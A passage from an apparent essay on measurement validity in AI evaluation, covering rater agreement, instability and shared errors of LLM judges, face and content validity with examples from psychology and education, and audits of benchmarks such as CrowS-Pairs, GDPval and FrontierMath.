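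A fixed threshold also doesn't account for which answers were rated. The two raters with the 5.3% error rate would score above a threshold of 0.6 on the balanced set and below it on the lopsided one. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four LLM judges reached an alpha of 0.867, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. But the 250 responses came in equal numbers from five bands of the score range. If responses normally cluster in a few of those bands, the even spread would have raised alpha. The level of agreement needed also depends on the intended use. Moderate agreement may be enough to compare two models' averages over a thousand answers, where random errors mostly cancel, but not to decide whether a single answer is safe.

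### LLM judges against people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but chance probably explains only part of it. If the two verdicts were equally common, correcting 85% raw agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.70. Some of the gap may come from judges picking a winner when people called a tie, because the raw figure excludes those comparisons and kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where one answer in every pair is correct, the gap averaged only 10 points.

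How well an AI judge agrees with people also depends on what the people were labeling. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records whether answers are objectively correct. Its MT-Bench rank would therefore be a poor reason to use it to mark mathematics.

### Steady totals, changing verdicts

An LLM judge may also disagree with itself. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Yorke used the same 500 coding and mathematics prompts throughout, with the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, so that only the judging could vary. The judge, GPT-4.1, saw each pair of answers in both orders and each time chose one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. The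 average of the two verdicts decides whether GPT-4.1 mini wins, ties or loses on that prompt, and averaging these results over all prompts gives a score between 0 and 100.

The eight instruction setups combine three choices. The judge uses either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, it either reasons before the verdict or returns only a label, and it either gets a description of the task as coding assistance or gets none. The default is Arena-Hard's criteria with reasoning and no description. Yorke ran the default three times and the other setups twice, all on one day in October 2026, with a fixed model version at temperature zero. These are the results for the default and for the three setups that differ from it in one choice:

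| Setup | Average total | Outcomes that differ from the default's | Outcomes that change on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% |
| With coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Although 21.2% of outcomes changed between runs, the total moved by only about a point because the changes mostly canceled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. Most changed to or from a tie, and only about 2% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. The closest comparisons were the least stable. A rerun changed the outcome for 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the largest margins.

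New instructions have an effect only if they change more outcomes than rerunning the same instructions does. Yorke therefore takes the share of outcomes that changed between two setups and subtracts their average rerun rate. The difference is 3.8 points for the coding description, 6.7 for the accuracy criteria and 28.2 for the label-only setup, which also drops several other instructions. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

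The label-only setup was much more repeatable than the default, but that doesn't mean it was a better judge. A judge can be perfectly repeatable by calling every comparison a tie, and the label-only setup called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default.

Linearly weighted kappa between the default runs averaged 0.763. Agreement between different judges was lower: 0.435 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.478 for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.549 for GPT-4.1 and Claude. These figures come from an earlier experiment in May, when Yorke ran each judge once and with different generation settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the model. They also include run-to-run noise, so it is fairer to compare them with 0.763 than with perfect agreement, 1. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the total by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes.

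A total score that is stable to within about a point is good enough to compare two models whose scores clearly differ, but a one-point change can alter a model's rank when many models have similar scores. The three default runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th against published results for 27 other models.

Single verdicts are much less dependable. Developers use them as training labels, to flag unsafe responses, and to find prompts on which a new version does worse. On one programming prompt, the default judge's verdict in the May experiment was reversed in an August rerun. In May, the judge had given a decisive win to a program that failed all three worked examples in the question, over one that passed them all.

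Yorke deliberately chose two models that were almost evenly matched, which produces many close calls. Verdicts on a pair with a wider gap would probably change less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The choice of judge affected rankings more than reruns did. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held when the judge was changed.

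### Physicians and a written rubric

Experts with a detailed rubric disagree too. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians marked whether chatbot replies met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these marks, covering 29,511 reply-criterion pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. A rough calculation that pools all the criteria gives a kappa of about 0.38.

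Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Lasting differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Missing information matters more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% of those where the sole uncertainty was medical, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Benchmark designers can add missing details to a conversation, though they can't settle open questions in medicine. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

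Nearly all the cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. It could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies and reports a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and experts, much higher than this. The studies covered various tasks, some probably easier to grade than HealthBench replies, so the higher kappa doesn't show that LLMs agree with physicians better than physicians agree with each other.

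### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three get the same answers wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, even though the judges agree perfectly (kappa = 1).

LLM judges seem closer to the second case. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. On all seven sets with ordered rating scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

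"Error" here means a difference from the human label, and some of the error may come from mistakes in the labels. The judges also read rewritten criteria, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLMs gave lower ratings than people did. Being stricter than people could therefore explain some of the pattern the judges share, but every judge's scores would still not match the human scale.

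Rerunning a language-model judge doesn't expose a consistent bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rerun reliability above 0.95 but also a strong position bias, meaning that they favored an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Evaluators can detect position bias by swapping the order of the answers. To find errors they haven't thought of, they need to compare the judge's scores with careful human grades of the same answers.

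### Noise or a contested construct?

That check assumes that a correct grade exists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite two traditions that differ on this point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors use the term "noise" for unwanted variation between professionals who judge the same case, and say organizations should measure and reduce it. Other researchers, including Aroyo and Welty, deny that each item has a single true label, and argue that raters also differ because the material is ambiguous, the guidelines are incomplete or the raters see things differently.

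The first view fits questions such as whether a program runs or a drug dose is safe. The second fits constructs that Jacobs and Wallach call essentially contested, such as fairness, which people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Two careful raters with different ideas of fairness can consistently disagree. Training them to apply one definition will raise kappa by choosing one side of the dispute, which may be fine if the benchmark's makers state which definition they chose.

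Asking raters to grade some answers twice helps show why their scores differ. If raters often reverse their own marks, the scores are noisy, and averaging more ratings will help. If raters repeat their own marks but differ from one another, they are applying different standards, and evaluators should find out why so they can correct a vague rubric or supply missing context. If the raters still disagree about what a good answer is, evaluators can report how many raters supported each mark, because a single label would not distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of experts support.

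## Do the test and its scores look reasonable, and what is that worth?

Raters can agree perfectly on the scores for a question that has little to do with the construct. The quickest way to check for this is to read the question. Face validity is the degree to which an instrument and its scores look reasonable to someone who examines them. In an editorial on face validity, Allen and colleagues attribute some of the confusion about the term to its different meanings in different sciences.

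Writers apply the term "face validity" to different things. Petersen (2024), a textbook chapter on validity, applies it to items, which have face validity if a typical nonexpert who reads them will believe they belong in the test. Jacobs and Wallach apply it to the scores. Wallach and colleagues apply it to the definition of the construct, the instrument and its scores.

Examining each of these separately helps, because a fault in one may not show in the others. Suppose researchers want to measure how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. Wallach and colleagues imagine a coworker who reads the definition and notices that it leaves out common slurs. The coworker might also object to the instrument, because its rule for combining annotators' marks ignores how much expertise each annotator has.

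Other faults show up only in the scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A value-added model gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The student tests behind those scores may have looked sensible, but it is hard to believe his teaching changed that much.

Scores can also look right when the instrument has a serious flaw. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, draws on several criminological theories, and Jacobs and Wallach expect most people to find its scores plausible. But it counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

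### Who should judge

Wallach and colleagues would let anyone judge face validity, including the developers, the people who will use the scores and the people the scores affect. Petersen, however, restricts it to laypeople and treats experts' opinions as evidence of content validity. *Sensitivity and specificity of conventional and new face validation* (2023), which tested 106 quality-of-life questions on older people, also argues that the judges should be an instrument's stakeholders, not experts in the field.

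The best person to judge a test depends on what might be wrong with it. Older people can tell whether they understand a question about their quality of life, while a specialist who has refined the wording for months may no longer notice that it is hard to understand. A mathematician is more likely to notice that the form of a problem gives away its answer. Developers know the instrument best, but their approval is the weakest evidence because they chose the items and have a reason to like them.

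### A more careful look

Benchmark papers usually print a few example items that the developers picked. A random sample is more informative. If 5% of a benchmark's items are broken, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though readers still have to recognize that it is broken.

Readers judge more independently if they don't know the benchmark's name or what each item is supposed to test. An evaluator can ask them to write down what each item seems to measure and how someone might get it right without the skill in question. If ten readers of a "reasoning" item all write "knowledge of chemistry", the developers have a specific objection to answer. Written answers also show whether readers who disagree noticed different faults or had different ideas of the construct.

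An evaluator can check scores by reading transcripts to see how the model got its marks. Surprising results, such as a small model beating a much larger one, are a natural place to start, but some of the transcripts should come from results that look normal. An evaluator who checks only surprising results will correct errors that contradict expectations and leave errors that confirm them. For example, an undeserved pass, like the one for the unreturned orders in τ²-Bench, would go unnoticed in a strong model's total score.

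### Is the appearance of validity evidence?

Face validity has been disputed since at least 1947, when Mosier warned that the concept is "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to demonstrate validity in any other way (quoted in Newfields, 2002, *Challenging the notion of face validity*). Newfields considers face validity cosmetic and of more concern to people who market tests than to people who develop them.

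Mosier did want examinations for government jobs to look valid as well as predict job performance, though. Popham (1990), in *Face Validity*, quotes his reasons from a later passage in the same article. A candidate who does badly on a test that looks impractical will blame the test. The look of a test also impresses legislatures and courts more easily than correlation coefficients do. And supervisors who have no confidence in the results won't use them well.

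Popham takes much the same position on tests for teachers, and calls face validity a political consideration rather than a psychometric one. When Arkansas made its teachers pass a test of basic skills, the mathematics problems were about tasks such as averaging test scores and managing a budget for classroom materials. Popham says this choice of problems somewhat reduced the teachers' union's resistance.

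He also describes two assessments that looked right but gave the state almost no information. In one, teachers submitted portfolios of lesson plans, exercises and tests they had written. After the union pressed officials to publish the detailed scoring criteria and gave its members guidelines and models, the portfolios earned top marks. In the other, observers watched new teachers in their own classrooms on dates announced well in advance. Teachers rehearsed, some with video recordings and consultants, and nearly everyone passed. Reading the assessment materials wouldn't have revealed either problem, because both came from how teachers prepared.

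Realism can also be expensive. Popham compares a multiple-choice test about classroom situations with a more expensive one in which teachers are filmed giving short lessons to specially assembled pupils. If scores on the two correlate very highly, he argues, the extra money only makes the test look more realistic.

In *Face Validity Revisited*, Nevo (1985) defended face validity. He proposed a four-facet definition and presented data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity reliably and validly, which answers the complaint that it is only casual opinion.

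*Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items* illustrates how consistent such judgments can be. The MMPI, or Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, is a true-or-false questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental disorders. In the study, 138 undergraduates rated how obviously each answer to its 566 items pointed to a disorder. Reliability, estimated from items that appear twice, was .98 for "true" answers and .91 for "false" ones. The men's ratings correlated .94 and .90 with the women's.

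These figures probably describe averages over many students, which are much steadier than one person's opinion. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula can roughly estimate how well two individual students would agree. With about 69 raters in each group, correlations of .94 and .90 between the averages imply a correlation of only about .1 to .2 between individuals. An average would need roughly 18 to 31 students to reach a reliability of .8. One colleague's opinion is therefore a poor measure of how a test looks to people in general, although one colleague can still spot a definite mistake.

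Even reliable ratings of an item's appearance don't show what the item measures. If 138 students agree that an item obviously concerns mental illness, we learn how people see the item, but not whether mentally ill people answer it differently from other people.

### Personality items that looked irrelevant

Jacobs and Wallach accept that face validity is subjective and needs supporting evidence, but they call it a prerequisite, arguing that an instrument whose scores don't look plausible is unlikely to pass the other checks. The MMPI is a good test of how widely this claim applies.

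Developers of earlier personality questionnaires chose items they thought fit the trait. People taking the test could often see what an item was about and adjust their answers, and the scores were often poorly related to anything outside the test. Faking is a serious problem when someone wants a particular result. Petersen gives the examples of a parent seeking custody and a defendant whose fitness to stand trial is in question.

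The MMPI's developers used a different method, empirical-criterion keying. They gave a large pool of items to patients with a certain diagnosis and to a comparison group, and kept the items that the two groups answered differently. They also used these responses to decide which answer counted toward the scale. Some of the items seem to have nothing to do with the disorder. For example, answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" counts toward depression.

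Paul Meehl, who later wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity with Cronbach, defended this approach in 1945. According to the University of Minnesota (2022) history of the MMPI, he argued that a response to a test item is itself a piece of verbal behavior, and that researchers can discover empirically what it is associated with. On this view, if depressed patients deny teasing animals more often than other people do, the answer carries information about depression whether or not it is true.

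The teasing item shows that not every item has to look relevant. It doesn't contradict Jacobs and Wallach, whose claim is about scores. A scale that gives high depression scores to depressed patients and low scores to most other people produces plausible results, even if some of its items look odd. Wallach and colleagues extend face validity to the instrument as well, but it would be a mistake to make a plausible-looking instrument a prerequisite too.

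Surprising scores are a better reason to investigate an instrument than to reject it, because sometimes the scores are correct and the expectation was wrong. An instrument that could only confirm what people already believed would be of little use.

Empirical keying can select items by chance. If researchers test 566 items at the usual 5% significance level, about 28 will appear to separate two groups that don't really differ. *Which Way is Up?*, a critique of the revised MMPI-2, calls the method precarious. Its example, the 57-item depression scale, also contains many statements that look relevant, such as "I cry easily", so the success of the whole scale doesn't show that the odd items contribute anything. Those items need to separate patients from other people again in a new sample, preferably from the population where psychologists will use the test. Without such evidence, an item that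 looks irrelevant should count against the test.

### Four benchmarks of stereotyping

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four fairness benchmarks built from contrasting sentences and found pairs that expressed no coherent stereotype. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test which sentences a language model rates as more likely, while WinoBias and Winogender test which person a system links a pronoun to. In each CrowS-Pairs item, one sentence is supposed to express a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other replaces that group with a different one. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the stereotyping sentence as more likely, and a score of 50% is supposed to mean that the model is unbiased.

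The audit compared what each benchmark claimed to measure with what its pairs actually contrasted. The pair in the title comes from StereoSet and opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon. In the continuation labeled as a stereotype, an exchange student becomes the star of the school's art shows and plays, and in the one labeled as the opposite, the student is the star of the football team. The opening sentence is about a food, and neither continuation expresses a familiar belief about Norwegians. Other pairs changed more than the social group, so a model's preference could have been a response to something else in the sentence.

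Pairs like these still affect the score. Suppose 40% of the pairs in a benchmark are meaningless and a model chooses between their sentences at random. If it picks the stereotype in 80% of the sound pairs, its total will be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50, or 68%, and it will look less biased than it is. If the faulty sentences also differ systematically, for example in how common their words are, the error could go in either direction, and a reader couldn't detect it from the total alone.

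The criticism had a limited effect. The makers of CrowS-Pairs added a warning to its project page that the benchmark may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues still described StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as "widely used". They don't give usage figures, and three of them, including Blodgett and Wallach, had worked on the audit.

### A convincing name

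The salmon item looks wrong as soon as someone reads it. Benchmarks with sensible items and an impressive name are harder to question. Wallach and colleagues point out that benchmarks of "mathematical reasoning" are based on different ideas of it. MATH refers to problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath refers to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Education scholars also disagree about what the term means. Someone who sees two benchmarks with the same label may assume that their scores describe the same skill, but a model could be good at competition problems and of little help to a research mathematician.

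Reading a test's items may not reveal what a model's success depends on. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some results on mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in the model's training data. An addition problem looks like a test of addition whichever numbers it contains, so researchers had to compare the scores with the training data to find this flaw.

Familiar human examinations are also persuasive because people know what it takes for a person to pass one. Someone who passes a law examination has usually spent years studying law and can't have memorized every published practice question, but a model's training data may include many of the questions with their answers. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply transferring competency tests from people to AI systems.

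Popham gives a hypothetical example of how a realistic format can mislead even when the subjects are human. Teachers watch recorded lessons, then either choose the best analysis from a list or discuss the lesson with an interviewer. The interview looks much more like a test of professional judgment, but the multiple-choice test is the better measure if assessors give higher marks to people who talk easily, regardless of what they know about teaching.

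## Does the test cover the concept it names?

Content validity is the degree to which an instrument covers the whole construct and nothing else. A hundred sensible algebra problems make a poor test of mathematical reasoning if there is no geometry. Reading the problems one at a time can reveal a bad problem, but not the missing topic. To assess content validity, evaluators need a written account of what the construct includes, which they can compare with the items and the scoring rule.

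Test developers can gather this evidence as they develop the test. They define the construct, divide it into parts, decide how much each part should count, write or sample items for each part, and ask experts to review the result.

### From a loose idea to a definition

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguish a background concept, which is everything people mean by a term, from a systematized concept, which is one explicit definition of it. Wallach and colleagues adapt this framework to AI and call the step from background concept to systematized concept "systematization". The resulting definition must specify which observable things count and how they relate to the concept.

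In their example of text that demeans social groups, the background concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. The evaluators might first limit it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then adopt a definition from earlier research, such as text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Careful readers could still disagree about many sentences, so the evaluators look for specific patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or urging people to treat its members like animals. The evaluators then define a count for each pattern and add up the counts.

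The evaluators do all this before anyone builds an instrument. They then operationalize the definition by choosing annotators, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilot studies. Keeping the two steps separate lets people without technical training argue about the definition, and it makes faults easier to locate. For example, someone with a disability might object that the list omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". Better annotation won't fix that, because the fault is in the definition. A bug that leaves one pattern out of the total can be fixed without changing the definition.

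Evaluators also have to specify which outputs the claim is about. Outputs from ordinary use suit a claim about what a typical user will see, while outputs from deliberate attacks are more useful to someone building safeguards. A random sample of a month's outputs would represent ordinary use, but a system nobody has used yet has none to sample. Replaying conversations from an older system doesn't solve the problem, because what people write depends on the replies they get. Evaluators can simulate users, but then they need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

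### Parts and weights

Suppose a benchmark is presented as a measure of scientific reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab would ask whether it covers hypothesis generation, experimental design, data interpretation, statistical inference and causal reasoning. A benchmark that tests only recall of scientific facts covers none of them.

The parts also need weights, which can decide which model ranks first. For example, model A might get 90% on interpreting data and 40% on designing experiments, while model B gets 60% and 75%. With equal weights, B wins by 67.5 to 65. If interpreting data counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 75 to 64.5. Equal weights might suit a claim about independent research, while giving more weight to interpreting data might suit a claim about routine laboratory work. If developers don't choose weights, parts with more items count for more.

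### Contested meanings, observables and structure

Contestedness, one of the three parts of content validity in Jacobs and Wallach's account, concerns whether people understand the construct in different ways. Researchers in some traditions require a single agreed understanding before anyone can establish content validity. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that developers state which understanding they are using. This is more practical, since the stricter rule would prevent anyone from measuring fairness.

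Substantive validity requires an instrument to include all and only the observable properties related to the construct. American health systems use risk models to select patients for programs that provide extra help with complex health problems. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needs. But cost also depends on access to care, so a very ill person who rarely gets to see a doctor can have low costs and therefore appear healthy.

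Health care costs mismeasure illness in two ways. They miss untreated illness (construct underrepresentation), and they vary with access to care (construct-irrelevant variance). In AI, a test of "coding ability" that only asks models to complete Python functions underrepresents the concept because it leaves out debugging, system design and code review. A reasoning test introduces irrelevant variance if it requires answers in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for structured data. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets no marks. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. For example, adding long debugging tasks would cover more of programming, but would also make scores depend more on the test harness.

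Structural validity concerns whether the scoring rule combines the parts in a way that matches the construct. The value-added model that Jacobs and Wallach examine treats a student's test score as roughly

*y* = *μ* + Σ *w*ₜ*τ*ₜ

where *μ* is the average for the district or state, *τ*ₜ is the effect of teacher *t*, and *w*ₜ is that teacher's share of the student's instruction time. The sum covers current and earlier teachers. It has no term for anything outside school, or for how one teacher's work builds on another's, so it can misjudge teachers even if every test score is accurate. The rule for demeaning text has a similar weakness. If evaluators simply add the counts, two comparisons with objects count as worse than one call to treat people like animals.

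### Causes and composites

Whether the parts of a test should correlate depends on how they relate to the concept being measured. Wallach and colleagues allow that a concept can either cause the things we observe or be defined by them. Anxiety is usually understood as a cause of worry, poor sleep and a racing heart, so answers to questions about these symptoms should correlate. If answers to one question don't correlate with the others, that question probably doesn't belong.

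The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies, is a composite of five signs. They give 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color, then add up the points. The signs often worsen together in a very sick baby, but the score would still be useful if they didn't, because each one matters to the baby's condition.

This difference affects how developers should edit a test. Removing one of twenty good anxiety questions makes the scores slightly less reliable but hardly changes what they mean. Removing heart rate from the Apgar score changes what the score measures, even if heart rate is the sign that correlates least with the others. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's causal definition, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it produce differences in the scores. That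 definition fits anxiety much better than it fits a composite such as the Apgar score, whose parts make up the construct.

Demeaning text, as Wallach and colleagues define it, is also a composite. A reply that compares a group to animals need not compare it to a disease. It is often unclear which kind of construct the developers of an AI benchmark have in mind. "Agentic capability" could be one ability that affects many tasks, or a name for several abilities that developers want an AI agent to have. In the second case, low correlations between the parts don't count against the benchmark, but the developers have to justify their choice of parts and weights.

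### Counting expert votes

The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarize expert reviews in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential to the construct. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* gives the formula for the content validity ratio:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *n* is the number of experts who call the item essential and *N* is the number who rate it. The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5, or 0.6.

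Eight votes out of ten is weaker support than it looks, because ten experts who decided by tossing coins would produce at least eight votes 5.5% of the time. If they voted this way on 100 items, about five would reach 0.6. Nine votes would be much more convincing, since coin tosses produce nine or more only about 1% of the time. These calculations assume that the experts vote independently, which is doubtful if they all trained in the same tradition.

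A more serious limitation is that experts can vote only on the items they see. Statistics By Jim, a website that explains statistical methods, notes that the ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but doesn't identify missing parts of the construct. Ten mathematicians could all vote that every algebra problem on a math test is necessary, giving each problem a ratio of 1, without noticing that the test has no geometry. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the experts to list the parts of the construct before they see any items.

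Voting also can't settle a dispute about what the construct means, because a panel of economists and a panel of nurses might each unanimously choose a different set of items for "patient benefit". And experts can't tell from an item whether a model will work out the answer or recall it from its training data.

Trying the items out can reveal some of the problems experts miss. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, point out that the main American testing standards combine expert review with pretesting on a representative sample. An item may be flawed if success on it is weakly or negatively correlated with success on the rest of the test. Developers of a composite need to be careful with this check, though, because an item can also fail it by being the only one that covers an important part of the construct.

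### What 445 benchmarks did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the developers of language-model benchmarks take steps like these. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

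The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's construct, tasks, scoring and claims. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged a Brennan–Prediger kappa of .524. This version of kappa assumes chance answers are spread evenly over the categories. On a yes-or-no question, .524 would mean the reviewers gave the same answer 76% of the time. Differences of a few points between the review's percentages therefore don't mean much.

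Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Some constructs, such as harmlessness, may have only contested definitions, so using one isn't necessarily a fault, but readers need to know which meaning the developers chose. Most benchmarks (61.2%) treated their construct as a combination of several abilities.

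The sampling of items was weaker. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, was used in 39.3% of benchmarks, and 12.3% of benchmarks used no other method. Only 17.1% made any use of random sampling, where developers define the set of possible tasks and draw from it at random. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, where developers deliberately choose items to cover different areas of a defined set. Targeted sampling can be reasonable because a small random sample may miss rare but important tasks.

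Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that reuses its questions can't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The questions represent competition problems well but not the calculations people might give a model.

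The first of their eight recommendations is to define the construct precisely, including what the benchmark leaves out, and to score the construct's parts separately. Developers should also test unrelated skills such as formatting separately, sample items that represent the whole range of tasks, and explain the limitations of any data they reuse. The other four recommendations are to check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyze the models' errors, and give reasons for believing the benchmark measures the construct.

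Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. GSM8K's developers describe the problems clearly, but a model can reason correctly and still lose a mark by miscalculating. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models submit a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate. They also say that claims about logical reasoning in general need a clearer justification.

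The review depends on what the papers report. A benchmark can have excellent items despite a poor write-up, or have a clearly defined construct but test something else. The benchmarks in the conference papers may also be unrepresentative of those that AI companies release themselves.

### Sampling from a list of jobs

OpenAI took a more systematic approach with GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), OpenAI started with nine industries that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. It then used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to find jobs in which at least 60% of the work is not physical. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks cover most of the official work activities for the 44 selected occupations. Professionals with an average of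 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

This design improves on convenience sampling because anyone can compare the benchmark with the list of occupations and see what is missing. It deliberately excludes physical work and smaller industries. The 1,320 tasks average only 30 per occupation, and the public set of 220 averages five, so a score for a single occupation would be based on very few tasks. If every task counts equally, the total also doesn't reflect how much each occupation contributes to GDP, despite the benchmark's name.

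GDPval covers many occupations, but not everything people do in them. OpenAI acknowledges that the test gives a model only one attempt at each task, so it doesn't measure whether the model can gather context over time or improve a draft after feedback. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes a related point about jobs that involve building relationships or working out what a client really wants. Such work is hard to turn into a written assignment with all the necessary files attached. High GDPval scores are therefore evidence that a model can complete well-specified assignments, which is only part of doing the job.

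Other researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations. The new tasks would take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for the public GDPval tasks, and come with a median of six reference files instead of one. But there are only about two tasks for each new occupation, too few to show much about performance in any one of them. Like GDPval's tasks, they start from a written request and supply the source files.

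### Errors in the answer key

The answer key is part of the instrument, so a wrong answer in it is also a content fault. On a math test, the error penalizes the skill the item was supposed to reward. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks do the same when they reject correct programs.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how long such errors can escape expert review. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark for the research organization Epoch AI, reported that expert mathematicians had checked every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the results, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed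 errors in 42% of the problems.

The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350 in total. The share corrected or removed was similar for the 50 hardest problems (38%) and the other 300 (43%).

The benchmark had grown since 2024, so the early estimate of 5% and the later figure of 42% don't cover exactly the same problems. But if the error rate was similar from the start, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the faulty problems. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer who reads through a solution can easily miss a small mistake.

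At first, the models' results would have been little help in finding faulty problems. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a statistical method for finding faulty items from patterns in models' answers. In the best case, 84% of the 50 items it ranked most suspicious were faulty. But such methods need some models to succeed where others fail. None of the six models that Epoch tested for the 2024 announcement solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so in those results a problem with a wrong answer in the key looked the same as one that was too hard.

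According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. We would expect this if the errors mostly caused any model that solved a faulty problem to lose marks. In the extreme case, if nobody could get a mark on any of the 147 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%, and a 10-point gap between two models on the sound problems would have shrunk to about 6 points on the whole test. Some of the faults were probably milder, but anyone who used the old scores to judge how much difficult mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

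## Do scores agree with measures of the same concept and differ from measures of others?

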